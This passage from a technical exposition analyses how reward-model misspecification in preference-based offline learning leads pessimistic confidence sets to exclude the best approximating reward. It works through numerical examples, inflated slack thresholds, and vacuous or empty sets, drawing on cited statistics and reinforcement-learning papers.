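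One-sided error, $\max_{x,a}\,[g_r(x,a)-g_{r^*}(x,a)]$, counts only overestimation. Pessimism depends on this measure in particular because, if a confidence set contains a reward that overrates no response, a policy's worst-case gain over the set cannot exceed its true gain. Neither $r_2$ nor $r_3$ overrates any response, but a learner that relied on $r_3$ alone would stay with $a$ and miss the gain of 1 from $b$.

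In the running example, $r_1$ is the best approximator on the log, $r_2$ has the smallest maximum error, and $r_2$ and $r_3$ tie for the least overestimation. In a class of four rewards for the same three responses, each measure has a different best reward. Bold marks the smallest error in each column.

| Value of $(a,b,c)$ | Largest error | Squared error on the log | Error when always answering $c$ | Largest overestimate |
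|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,\ 1,\ 2)$ | 4 | **0** | 4 | 4 |
| $(0,\ 0.8,\ -1.8)$ | **0.2** | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $(0,\ 1.5,\ -2)$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | **0** | 0.5 |
| $(0,\ 0,\ -3)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

A bound on the largest error is the strictest measure because it limits the other three, but it can be uninformative. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) uses a problem with a context $x$ between 0 and 1. One option always pays 0.5 on average, and the other pays 0 when $x$ is below 0.5 and 1 when it is above. Any linear function of $x$ has a largest error of at least 0.5 in predicting the second option's reward. The constant 0.5 and the least-squares line $-0.25+1.5x$ both achieve this minimum, but the constant predicts a tie between the options, while the line ranks them correctly at every $x$.

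Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore average the squared error over each policy that the class can induce, take the smallest average that any member achieves under that policy, and report the largest of these values over all such policies. The best member may differ between policies, but this makes almost no difference in the running example, where the square root of their measure is just under 0.2. Under a policy that answers $c$ once in 400 times and $b$ otherwise, $r_1$ is already as bad as $r_2$.

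Even if some reward in the class is never wrong by more than a small $\varepsilon$, a learner may be unable to find a response as close to the best as that accuracy suggests. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) considers a learner that can look up the exact reward of any response. With 1,000 features, the paper's lower bound implies that some problems require more than ten trillion look-ups to find a response within $2\varepsilon$ of the best. Finding one within about $91\varepsilon$ takes only about 8,000.

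### The likelihood projection

The likelihood projection is the member of the class with the highest expected log-likelihood, and the best-fitting reward converges to it as the log grows. Halbert White showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (*Econometrica*, Volume 50, Issue 1, 1982) that the estimate converges to a well-defined limit even if the model is wrong, although the limit may not be the quantity of interest.

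The lecture notes in Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive the measure that this limit minimizes. Let $P^*$ be the true label probabilities. Then

$$\mathbb E[\log P_r(y)] = \mathbb E[\log P^*(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P_r),$$

and the first term on the right does not depend on $r$. Maximizing the expected likelihood therefore means minimizing the KL divergence from the true label probabilities to the predicted ones, averaged over logged pairs. The theorem also requires a unique minimum. If the running example had a fourth reward, $(0,1,5)$, it would tie with $r_1$, and no amount of data on $a$ and $b$ could separate them.

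In the running example, this divergence is 0 for $r_1$, about 0.004 for $r_2$ and about 0.135 for $r_3$. The likelihood projection is therefore $r_1$, even though it has the largest error on $c$. A confidence set that tightens around the best fit must eventually exclude $r_2$.

The KL measure resembles the average squared error over the logged pairs, but it weights each pair by the slope of $\sigma$, so errors on lopsided comparisons count for less. Suppose half the logged pairs are evenly matched, half have a true difference of 5, and the class contains only two rewards. The first is wrong by 0.5 on the even pairs and right on the lopsided ones. The second is right on the even pairs but predicts 4 instead of 5 on the lopsided ones. The second has four times the squared error but less than a sixth of the KL divergence, so it is the likelihood projection.

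The projection also depends on which pairs or contexts the log contains. In the problem of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, a line fitted to data spread evenly over contexts ranks the two options correctly. A learner that follows this line tries the variable option only when $x$ is above 0.5, where that option's mean reward is always 1. The line fitted to the data it then collects is the constant 1, which favours the variable option everywhere. In their simulations, an algorithm that assumed a linear reward alternated between performing well and badly in this way as it collected new data.

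Amortila and colleagues show how much worse the projection can be than the function in the class with the smallest worst-case error. They study least squares on noisy rewards, but the mechanism is the same. One function in the class is wrong by 0.1 everywhere. Another is wrong by just under 0.5 on 4 percent of the logged data and exactly right on the rest. The second has a slightly lower average squared error on the log, so least squares picks it given unlimited data. If a policy's responses all fall in that 4 percent, the error on them is almost 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the first function.

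Misspecification also changes how the estimate varies around its limit. The usual formula for its variance assumes that the curvature of the log-likelihood matches the variance of its slope, which is guaranteed only for a correct model. The sandwich estimator, described in Stanford's notes, estimates the two quantities separately and gives valid intervals for the projection.

### Sources of misspecification

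**Missing features.** A reward cannot depend on anything that its features leave out. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case with three prompts, three ways of responding (A, B and C), and a model that represents all three prompts identically. A ranks first on two prompts and last on one, while C ranks second on every prompt. C has the highest total true reward, but the fitted reward ranks A highest because A wins four of its six pairings and C wins only three.

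Evidence from trained reward models is harder to interpret. In *Helping or Herding*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model for each of three tasks. The 25 reward models for a given size and task had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data of the same kind. But when two models with different initial training each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time on two of the tasks. Averaging such models, or penalizing their disagreement, reduced overoptimization but did not remove errors that all the models shared, such as scoring formulaic answers too highly on the chat assistant task.

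Eisenstein and colleagues point out that uncertainty sets like that of Zhu and colleagues account for the finite number of comparisons, but not for limits in the representations the model learned before training on those comparisons. The errors their models shared are consistent with such a limit, but also with annotators who really did favour formulaic answers, since all the models for a task learned from the same labels.

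**Annotators with different values.** According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), real datasets pool anonymous annotators whose tastes, values and expertise differ widely. Even if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, the pool generally does not. Suppose half the annotators assign three responses rewards of 0, 3 and 6, and the other half are indifferent. In the pooled data, the second response beats the first 73 percent of the time, and the third beats the second also 73 percent of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the third would therefore beat the first 88 percent of the time, but it does so only 75 percent of the time. No reward function fits all three percentages, so enlarging the reward class does not help.

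Pooling can even reverse a ranking. If 60 percent of annotators prefer $b$ to $a$ by 2 and 40 percent prefer $a$ to $b$ by 5, the average reward favours $a$ by 0.8. Yet $b$ wins 53 percent of the comparisons, and the fitted reward favours $b$ by 0.12. A population in which everyone prefers $b$ by 0.12 would produce the same labels, so the labels alone do not determine which response has the higher average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves in general that, without information about the annotators, no method can learn the ranking by average reward. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that also using each annotator's decision time can recover the average preference if rewards are linear and annotators share the parameter that links preference strength to speed.

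*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that the reward models it examined consistently favour the opinions of some sociodemographic groups over others. This bias is a problem for any target that weights people equally, but the finding does not show that pooling is the cause, because overall agreement with people's opinions depended more on the choice of reward model than on the demographic group. In most datasets, it is also hard to tell real disagreement about a prompt from a careless label. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes its Community Alignment dataset as the first with several annotators on the same prompts, and at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts.

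The true reward may belong to the class while the logistic link from rewards to choices is wrong. Suppose annotators click at random 10 percent of the time. With a true reward difference of 6, they then prefer the better response 95 percent of the time instead of 99.8 percent, and a Bradley-Terry fit to that pair gives a difference of 2.9. A true difference of 1 shrinks only to 0.89, so larger differences shrink more.

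The evidence for this source is mostly mathematical. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that, for any choice probabilities, if every response has its own free reward, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a response beats an alternative drawn at random. Suppose people choose $b$ over $a$ 60 percent of the time, $a$ over $c$ 95 percent of the time and $b$ over $c$ 55 percent of the time. If all three are drawn equally often for the log, $a$ has a Borda score of 0.62 and $b$ has one of 0.55, so the fitted reward puts $a$ above $b$, but removing $c$ from the log reverses the order.

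### Sampling error and corrupted labels

Sampling error, the gap between the fitted reward and the likelihood projection, shrinks as the log grows, while approximation error stays. The two errors can reinforce or offset each other. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) splits the mean squared error of a fitted function into the error of the closest member of the class, the distance of the fit from that member, and a cross term that can have either sign. Suppose the closest member underrates a response by 0.2. If a small log pushes the fit down by another 0.3, the squared error is 0.25. If it pushes the fit up by 0.3, the squared error is 0.01.

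Poor coverage and misspecification are separate problems, though they often occur together. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that a misspecified class with good coverage leads to a confident but wrong fit, because the bias does not appear as uncertainty. The running example has both problems. Comparisons that include $c$ would reveal the error in $r_1$ and make $r_2$ the likelihood projection, but the class would still be misspecified, since $r_2$ underrates $b$ by 0.2.

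When labels are corrupted, the class may still contain the true reward. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) treats corruption and misspecification separately for a learner that collects its own data. Under corruption, an adversary may alter the observed reward in at most $C$ rounds, and for fixed $C$ the resulting average loss per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Under misspecification, however, the bound of Krishnamurthy and colleagues includes a loss per round proportional to the average misspecification error, however long the learner runs.

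More data do not help either if the share of bad labels stays constant. Flipping 20 percent of the labels between $a$ and $b$ lowers $b$'s win rate from 73 to 64 percent, and the fitted difference converges to 0.57 instead of 1. Having careful annotators relabel the same pairs would correct the fitted difference but not the problem with $r_1$, which fits correct labels for $a$ and $b$ perfectly and still overrates $c$ by 4.

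## When the set drops the best approximator

In the running example, a pessimistic learner needs its confidence set to contain $r_2$, the best approximator by maximum error, because $r_2$ is the reward that shows $c$ is bad without underrating $b$ by much. But the likelihood projection is $r_1$, which overrates $c$ by 4. As the log grows, both standard sets shrink around $r_1$ and eventually exclude $r_2$.

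### A fixed slack and a growing deficit

Write $\bar r$ for the likelihood projection. For any other reward $r$ in the class, the amount by which $r$ fits comparison $i$ worse than $\bar r$ is

$$T_i(r)=\log P_{\bar r}(y_i)-\log P_r(y_i).$$

A single $T_i(r)$ can be negative, but its mean over logged pairs and labels is

$$\Delta_r=\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P_r)-\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P_{\bar r}),$$

which is positive unless $r$ ties with the projection. The best-fitting reward $\hat r$ fits the log at least as well as $\bar r$ does, so

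$$\ell(\hat r)-\ell(r)\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^n T_i(r)\ \approx\ n\Delta_r.$$

The version space keeps $r$ only while the left-hand side is at most the slack $\zeta$. For a finite class the slack of Zhan and colleagues is $\log(N/\delta)$ at every sample size, a value that follows from the likelihood-ratio argument given earlier. The deficit grows in proportion to $n$ and the slack stays put, so they cross at a critical sample size of about

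$$n_r=\frac{\zeta}{\Delta_r}.$$

This formula does not depend on responses outside the log. A reward that is very accurate on every response a new policy might give, but slightly off on the logged pairs, therefore leaves the set just as soon as one that is slightly off everywhere.

The set can drop a reward early. Suppose the projection matches the label probabilities, and $r$ gets the reward difference wrong by $e$ on pairs whose better response wins with probability $p$. Then $\Delta_r\approx p(1-p)e^2/2$, which gives $n_r\approx 8\zeta/e^2$ for evenly matched pairs. In a class of a million rewards with $\delta=0.05$, the slack $\zeta$ is 16.8, so a reward that is wrong by 0.1 stays in the set for about 13,000 comparisons. Halving the error quadruples that number. For infinite classes the slack grows with $n$, roughly as $d\log n$ in the linear case, which delays the drop but doesn't prevent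 it.

### Three rewards as the log grows

The class $\{r_1,r_2,r_3\}$ has a slack of $\log(3/0.05)=\log 60\approx4.09$. The expected deficit per comparison is 0.135 for $r_3$, which scores $b$ slightly below $a$, and 0.00405 for $r_2$. Dividing the slack by these deficits gives critical sample sizes of about 30 for $r_3$ and 1,010 for $r_2$.

| Comparisons of $a$ with $b$ | Rewards in the set | Answer chosen | Guaranteed gain over $a$ | True gain | Loss |
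|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to about 30 | $r_1,r_2,r_3$ | $a$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| about 30 to 1,010 | $r_1,r_2$ | $b$ | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| more than about 1,010 | $r_1$ | $c$ | 2 | $-2$ | 3 |

In the first row, $b$ is risky under $r_3$, so the learner stays with the reference answer. In the second row, $b$ is better than $a$ under both $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the gain of $c$ under $r_2$ is still $-2$. Because no answer's gain under $r_2$ exceeds its true gain, no policy's guaranteed gain can exceed its true gain while $r_2$ is in the set. In the third row, $r_2$ is no longer in the set, and the guaranteed gain of $c$ is 4 too high. Between the second and third rows, the learner switches from the best answer to the worst one because it collected more data of the same kind, with correct labels.

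The boundaries in the table are averages. Each comparison adds 0.058 to the deficit of $r_2$ if $b$ wins and subtracts 0.142 if $a$ wins, so the standard deviation of the total is $0.089\sqrt n$. At $n=5{,}000$ the deficit averages about 20 with a standard deviation of about 6, and $r_2$ stays in the set in roughly one log in 200. At 1,010 comparisons it stays in the set in half of logs, and at 300 it has been dropped in about 3 percent. The learner's guaranteed gain only rises, from 0 to 0.8 to 2, so the learner could easily pass through the whole good range with no sign that it had done so.

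Liu and colleagues replace the set with a penalty for poor fit, which fails more gradually. Without its KL term, the penalty on $r_2$ in the running example is about $0.00405/w$, where $w$ is the weight on the worst-case value. Once $w$ falls below about 0.02, the learner starts answering $c$ some of the time. Below about 0.003, this mixture is worse than always answering $a$. Their theorem requires $w$ to shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, so $w$ always falls below both thresholds when the log is large enough.

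### With the true reward in the class

Adding $r^*=(0,1,-2)$ as a fourth member raises the slack slightly, to $\log 80\approx4.38$. By the general guarantee, the set then contains $r^*$ with probability at least 0.95 at any given sample size. While $r^*$ is in the set, the guaranteed gain of $c$ is at most $-2$, so the learner does not choose $c$. The learner moves from $a$ to $b$ at about 32 comparisons and stays there. When $r_2$ drops out of the set at about 1,080 comparisons, the only change is that the guaranteed gain of $b$ rises from 0.8 to 1.

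In this example the protection is certain. Each logged label has the same probability under $r^*$ as under $r_1$, so a version space contains both rewards or neither, and all the other members assign $c$ a reward of $-2$.

Adding a reward that is only close to $r^*$ does not have this effect. Suppose we add $(0,\,0.9,\,-2)$ instead, which is wrong by 0.1 on one response and right on the others. It stays in the confidence set until about 4,400 comparisons, and then the learner chooses $c$. Reducing the approximation error from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore delays the failure fourfold but does not prevent it. Adding a reward that fits the logged pairs exactly and does not overrate $c$ does prevent it here. The true reward always meets both conditions, but $(0,1,-3)$ would also work.

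### The ellipsoid

The ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues also shrinks around the likelihood projection, so it eventually excludes every weight vector whose predicted reward differences on the logged pairs differ from the projection's. The critical sample size is again inversely proportional to the squared distance, but an extra factor of $1/\gamma^2$ makes it much larger.

In a one-feature class where the reward is $\theta$ times length, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ have lengths 0, 1 and 2, the projection is $\theta=1$, which is $r_1$ again. The member with the smallest maximum error is $\theta=-1/3$, which is off by $4/3$ on both $b$ and $c$. It is a poor reward, but like every member with $\theta\le0$, it does not rank $c$ above $a$. With a size limit of 2 on $\theta$, $\delta=0.05$, the regularization that Zhu and colleagues recommend and their unspecified constant set to 1, the ellipsoid excludes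 $\theta=-1/3$ at about 11,000 comparisons and the last nonpositive $\theta$ at about 22,000. The learner answers $a$ and loses 1 until about 22,000 comparisons, then answers $c$ and loses 3. It never answers $b$, because no reward proportional to length ranks $b$ first.

The linear assumption is still standard. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) builds this kind of confidence set on a linear reward over fixed features, and describes this assumption as consistently used in recent theory.

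There is a second problem, which concerns the projection itself. The radius of Zhu and colleagues relies on a worst-case slope and an unknown constant, so a practitioner who wants a usable ellipsoid would calibrate it from the estimated covariance of $\hat\theta$. Setting the slope of the loss to zero at $\hat\theta$ and expanding around the projection $\bar\theta$ gives, for large $n$,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,H^{-1}JH^{-1},$$

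$$H=\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(\bar\theta^\top u)\,uu^\top\big],\qquad J=\mathbb E\big[(y-\sigma(\bar\theta^\top u))^2\,uu^\top\big].$$

This is the Huber–White sandwich formula applied to comparisons. It reduces to the usual $H^{-1}/n$ only if $J=H$, which a correct model guarantees because the squared error of a label then has mean $\sigma(1-\sigma)=\sigma'$. White also found that the standard Wald, Lagrange multiplier and likelihood-ratio tests are invalid under misspecification, so setting the slack of a version space from the usual likelihood-ratio table has the same problem. White worked with the likelihood of whole observations. *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, by Vuong, extends the results to conditional likelihoods, which preference learning uses when it models the label given the pair.

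The difference can be large when a log mixes small and large length gaps. Suppose that in 90 percent of the pairs the responses differ by one unit of length and the longer one is better by 3. In the other 10 percent they differ by five units but are equally good, because the extra text is padding. The best-fitting weight on length is about 0.78, which is much too low for the first kind of pair and much too high for the second. Its standard error is $2.0/\sqrt n$ by the usual formula and $4.7/\sqrt n$ by the sandwich formula. A nominal 95 percent interval based on the usual formula would contain the projection about 60 percent of the time. The usual standard error can also be too large. Buja and colleagues note that, in regression, the two kinds of standard error can differ by arbitrary amounts in either direction. They also note that the randomness of the regressors, here the choice of which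 pairs go into the log, adds sampling variability when the model is wrong.

A sandwich covariance can arise even when the reward class is correct. When annotators rank several responses at once, a common shortcut splits each ranking into pairs and fits them as if they were independent comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that, under realizability, the resulting estimate still converges to the true weights, but its covariance has the sandwich form because pairs from the same ranking are dependent.

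The correction is less useful than it sounds. *A Pivot-Based Improvement to Sandwich-Based Confidence Intervals* (2015) reports that, in small samples, sandwich intervals typically contain their target much less often than claimed. For large samples, David Freedman observes in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012) that if the model is nearly correct, so are the usual standard errors, and the correction hardly matters. If the model is badly wrong, the estimate converges to the wrong parameter, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) summarizes his point. The second case is the one that matters for the pessimistic learner. In the length class above, all logged pairs have the same gap, so the two formulas agree and the learner still chooses $c$.

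### Sets that are valid for the projection

A defender of pessimism could answer that these sets were designed for correctly specified classes, and that statisticians know how to build sets for misspecified ones. *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2023) gives a general construction for sets that contain the projection with the stated probability, under weak conditions, whether or not the model is correct.

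The ordinary slack does not guarantee that the version space keeps the projection. In the running example $r_1$ is safe because it predicts the labels exactly. Suppose instead that the class contains two rewards. The first puts $b$ ahead of $a$ by 1.1 and predicts that $b$ wins three quarters of the time, while the second puts $b$ behind by 1.1 and predicts that it wins one quarter of the time. The annotators are almost evenly split, with a minute lean towards $b$, so the first reward is the projection. Each win for $b$ raises the first reward's lead in log-likelihood by 1.1, and each loss lowers it by the same amount. After 10,000 comparisons the gap between wins and losses has a standard deviation of 100, but a slack of $\log 40\approx3.7$ allows a gap of only 3. The version space then almost always contains a single reward, and nearly half the time it is the wrong one. For any fixed lean,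 enough data would make the version space keep the projection, but at every sample size some smaller lean causes the same failure. Park and colleagues prove this for a closely related set, which uses one part of the data for a preliminary fit and the rest for the likelihood comparison.

They trace the failure to the threshold. Measured per comparison, the slack shrinks as $1/n$, while the average log-likelihood ratio between two wrong models fluctuates by an amount that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. Their remedy keeps the statistic and changes the threshold:

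1. Split the log into two parts and fit a pilot reward $\hat r_1$ to the first.
2. On the $n_0$ comparisons in the second part, compute for each reward $r$ the average of $\log P_{\hat r_1}(y_i)-\log P_r(y_i)$.
3. Keep $r$ if this average is at most $z_\alpha\hat s_r/\sqrt{n_0}$, where $\hat s_r$ is the standard deviation of the terms and $z_\alpha$ is the normal quantile, 1.645 for a 95 percent set.

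The confidence set is valid because the projection has the smallest KL divergence in the class, so whatever the pilot is, the expected average log-likelihood ratio of the pilot to the projection is at most zero. Only sampling noise can push the average over the threshold, and the central limit theorem limits how often that happens. The proof doesn't need a correct model, but it does need log-likelihood ratios without extreme tails, which bounded rewards ensure. Park and colleagues add a little artificial noise to handle rewards nearly identical to the pilot.

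In the running example, this set also keeps $r_2$ longer. The total deficit it allows grows as $\sqrt{n_0}$, so $r_2$ stays in the set until $n_0\approx(1.645\times0.0887/0.00405)^2\approx1{,}300$, or about 2,600 comparisons in all, compared with 1,010 before. A variant based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at every sample size and uses a single threshold for the whole class, keeps $r_2$ until about 220,000 comparisons. But the deficit still eventually exceeds the allowance, because the deficit grows as $n$ and the allowance as $\sqrt n$. Park and colleagues prove that their exact sets shrink to the projection. Statisticians want this property in a confidence set, but it is also why $r_2$ is removed.

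The construction is sound, but its target is wrong for this purpose, because the projection is the best reward in the class on the logged pairs, and the learner needs one that is reliable on the responses its new policy will give.

Park and colleagues allow other targets. Each measure of divergence between distributions has its own projection, and they recommend the Hellinger or total variation distance where the KL projection is unstable, meaning that a tiny change in the data distribution moves it a long way. Changing the target doesn't help here, because every such measure compares predicted and actual label probabilities on the logged pairs, and $r_1$ has zero divergence under all of them.

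The version space can still drop $r_2$ when the log includes comparisons with $c$, which the example's log lacks. Suppose one comparison in a thousand sets $a$ against $c$. A log of 100,000 then contains 100 of these, and $c$ loses about 88 of them, whereas $r_1$ predicts that it wins 88. On those 100 comparisons, the log-likelihood of $r_1$ is about 152 units lower than that of $r_2$. On the other 99,900, the log-likelihood of $r_2$ is about 405 units lower than that of $r_1$, because $r_2$ repeats an error of 0.2 many times. So $r_1$ is still the KL projection, the version space still drops $r_2$, and the learner still chooses $c$ even though $c$ lost most of its 100 direct comparisons. The Hellinger and total variation projections are also still $r_1$. The KL projection becomes $r_2$ only when more than about one comparison in 377 involves $c$.

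If the class had contained the true reward, this thin coverage would have been enough, because $r_1$ would have dropped out after about 2,900 comparisons. Amortila and colleagues describe the same contrast in regression. When the model is correctly specified, a classical argument based on the ratio between the new distribution and the logged one shows that a fit that becomes accurate on the log also becomes accurate on the new distribution. They call the understanding of how such a shift interacts with misspecification still fairly immature. The ratio argument multiplies the average squared error on the log by a factor that is a thousand in this case. Under realizability that error goes to zero, so the product does too. Here the average squared error of $r_1$ settles at 0.016, which is smaller than the 0.04 of $r_2$ and comes entirely from an error of 4 on $c$.

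To keep $r_2$ at large sample sizes, the learner must increase the tolerated deficit in proportion to the size of the logged dataset. For a different offline problem, *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) similarly aims for a threshold large enough that the set contains the best approximation in the class when the class does not contain the true function.

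## Widening the set, and when it becomes vacuous

Inflation enlarges the radius of a confidence set to allow for approximation error as well as sampling error. The allowance for sampling error shrinks as the logged data grows, but the allowance for approximation error does not, so the set stops tightening at some width. If that width is large enough, the best approximator stays in the set at every sample size. But the set may then also contain rewards under which every departure from the reference policy looks bad, in which case the learner gains nothing from its data.

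### A threshold with a part that does not shrink

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) gives the inflation explicitly for problems with many steps. The learner models the value of taking an action in a state and then following a policy $\pi$. The true value function satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. A candidate function's Bellman error is the amount by which it violates this equation at each state and action. For each policy, the learner estimates the mean squared Bellman error of every function in a class $\mathcal F$ and keeps those whose error is below a threshold. The policy's guaranteed value is the lowest value that any remaining function gives it at the starting state.

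With $n$ logged steps and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the threshold is

$$\varepsilon_r=\frac{139\,V_{\max}^2\log\big(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta\big)}{n}+39\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. The first part covers sampling error and does the work of the slack $\log(N/\delta)$ in the likelihood-based set. In the second part, $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ is an approximation error. For each policy, Xie and colleagues look for the function whose mean squared Bellman error is smallest under the worst distribution of states and actions that any policy in $\Pi$ could produce, and $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ is a bound on that error. The second part keeps this function in the set however large the log is. Its accuracy extends to whatever policy the learner ends up choosing, which is not true of the likelihood projection.

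Because $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ is a squared error, an error of 0.02 enters the threshold as 0.0004. Suppose $V_{\max}=1$, the learner has a million functions and a million policies, and $\delta=0.05$. The first part of the threshold is then about $4{,}260/n$. No squared Bellman error can exceed 1, so the threshold excludes nothing until the log has about 4,300 steps. The second part is 0.0156, and the first falls below it at about 273,000 steps. After that, more data can at most halve the threshold, so the set always allows a root-mean-square error of 0.125, about six times the 0.02 it was meant to allow for.

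The factor of 39 comes from a loose bound in the proof on a cross term between the two kinds of error, and it can make the learner too cautious. In a one-step problem, the Bellman error is the error in the reward. Suppose the log of the running example recorded noisy reward differences between $a$ and $b$ instead of choices. Then $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ would be 0.04, the squared error of $r_2$ on $b$, and the second part of the threshold would be 1.56. This threshold would also admit $r_3$, which has a squared error of 1.21 and scores $b$ below $a$. The learner would stay with $a$ at every sample size, although any inflation between 0.04 and 1.21 would eventually lead it to $b$.

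For a comparator $\pi$ that the log covers, Xie and colleagues bound the regret, up to a constant factor, by

$$H V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{D_\pi\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+H\sqrt{D_\pi(\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}+\varepsilon_{\mathcal F,\mathcal F})}.$$

Here $H$ is the effective number of steps, which is 1 in a one-step problem. The coverage term $D_\pi$ is the largest ratio of a function's mean squared Bellman error under $\pi$ to its mean squared Bellman error on the log. The proof follows the regret decomposition for one-step problems. The guaranteed value of the chosen policy can exceed its true value by at most the retained function's approximation error under that policy, which is no more than $H\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}$. The rest of the bound is the width of the set for the comparator.

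The term $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F,\mathcal F}$ is specific to problems with many steps and measures how far outside the class a function can land after one application of the Bellman equation. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that a class containing the target function is often not enough to learn it when there are many steps. With one step and a logging policy in $\Pi$, $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F,\mathcal F}$ is no larger than $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$. An approximation error of 0.02 and $D_\pi=25$ then give a second term of up to 0.14 before the constant factor, and more data does not reduce it.

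The guarantee of doing no worse than the policy that produced the data also weakens. Xie and colleagues bound the possible loss relative to that policy by a sampling term plus a term of order $H\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}+\varepsilon_{\mathcal F,\mathcal F}}$. Zhan and colleagues measure every policy by its gain over the reference policy. This removes the sampling term but not the error of the retained reward, so the chosen policy's true gain can be below zero by as much as that error.

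If the log only partly covers a comparator, the bound also includes how much the functions left in the set disagree where there is no data. Widening the set increases this disagreement, because it adds functions that fit the log less well and may differ more elsewhere.

Searching the threshold set exactly is impractical, so Xie and colleagues also analyse a version that penalizes each function for poor fit, much as Liu and colleagues do for preferences. The bound for this version contains the cube root of $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ instead of the square root. For an error of 0.02 in a one-step problem with $V_{\max}=1$, the term grows from 0.02 to about 0.07.

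### Slack that grows with the log

The likelihood-based set allows the same correction. Instead of a fixed slack, the learner uses

$$\zeta_n=\log\frac N\delta+s\,n,$$

where $s$ is a tolerated deficit per comparison. A reward whose expected deficit $\Delta_r$ is below $s$ stays in the set with unlimited data. One with a larger deficit drops out at about $n=\log(N/\delta)/(\Delta_r-s)$ comparisons.

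In the running example, $r_2$ has a deficit of 0.00405 per comparison and $r_3$ has a deficit of 0.135. The learner's answers depend on $s$ as follows.

| Slack per comparison $s$ | Answers as the log grows | Loss with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a$, then $b$ from about 30, then $c$ from about 1,010 | 3 |
| 0.003 | $a$, then $b$ from about 31, then $c$ from about 3,900 | 3 |
| 0.05 | $a$, then $b$ from about 48 | 0 |
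| 0.12 | $a$, then $b$ from about 270 | 0 |
| 0.2 | always $a$ | 1 |

Any $s$ below 0.00405 only delays the switch to $c$. With $s$ between 0.00405 and 0.135, the learner settles on $b$. Above 0.135, $r_3$ never leaves the set. Since $r_3$ assigns both $b$ and $c$ a lower reward than $a$, no policy then has a positive guaranteed gain, and the learner answers $a$ permanently.

This last set is vacuous: in its worst case, no policy scores higher than the reference policy. A vacuous set can still be valid, and this one contains all three rewards in the class. It causes no harm relative to the reference policy, but it makes the log useless.

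The lower boundary is less sharp than it appears in the table. Even with $s=0.005$, which exceeds the deficit of $r_2$, sampling noise can push $r_2$ out of the set. This happens most often near 4,300 comparisons, in about one log in 12. With $s=0.01$ the risk is negligible at every sample size.

The upper boundary depends on what else the class contains. A reward that scores all responses equally predicts an even chance in every comparison, so its loss is $\log 2\approx0.693$ per comparison on any logged data. The best possible loss in the running example is 0.582, because the labels are noisy, so a constant reward has a deficit of 0.111. It gives every policy a gain of zero, which makes any set that contains it vacuous. Adding it to the class therefore lowers the upper boundary from 0.135 to 0.111.

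A linear class contains the constant reward, with all weights zero, and so does almost any neural network class, so it is a convenient test for vacuity. If annotators agree with the best reward in the class only 65 percent of the time on every pair, that reward's loss is 0.647 and the constant reward's loss is only 0.046 higher. A slack that allows for an error of about 0.6 in the reward differences would already include the constant reward, because the true difference in such a pair is also about 0.6. Inflating the set therefore leaves room for improvement only if the errors it allows for are smaller than the differences between responses that the learner hopes to exploit.

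### Sets with no rewards left

A confidence set can also be empty if the learner tests each reward on its own against an absolute threshold. The version space is never empty, because it compares each reward with the best fit, which always passes. Suppose the class contains only $r_2$ and $r_3$, and the learner keeps a reward if the observed win rate of $b$ is within two standard errors of the predicted rate. The true rate is 73 percent, while $r_2$ predicts 69 percent and $r_3$ predicts 48 percent. In a typical log, $r_3$ fails after about 15 comparisons and $r_2$ after about 500, which leaves the set empty.

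The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so every policy would have the same guaranteed value, and the learner needs a fallback such as the reference policy. If the threshold would keep the true reward with high probability, an empty set means that either the log is an unlikely one or the model of rewards and choices is wrong. A non-empty set does not show that the model is right. With $r_1$ in the class, the same test almost always keeps at least $r_1$, the reward that overrates $c$.

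Xie and colleagues' threshold falls between the two kinds. It limits how far a function's squared error can exceed that of the best regression on the same target. In a one-step problem the target is the observed reward, so the best-fitting function always passes. In a multi-step problem the target depends on the function being tested, so every function in the class can fail if $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ is set too low.

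### Linear rewards and the $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ term

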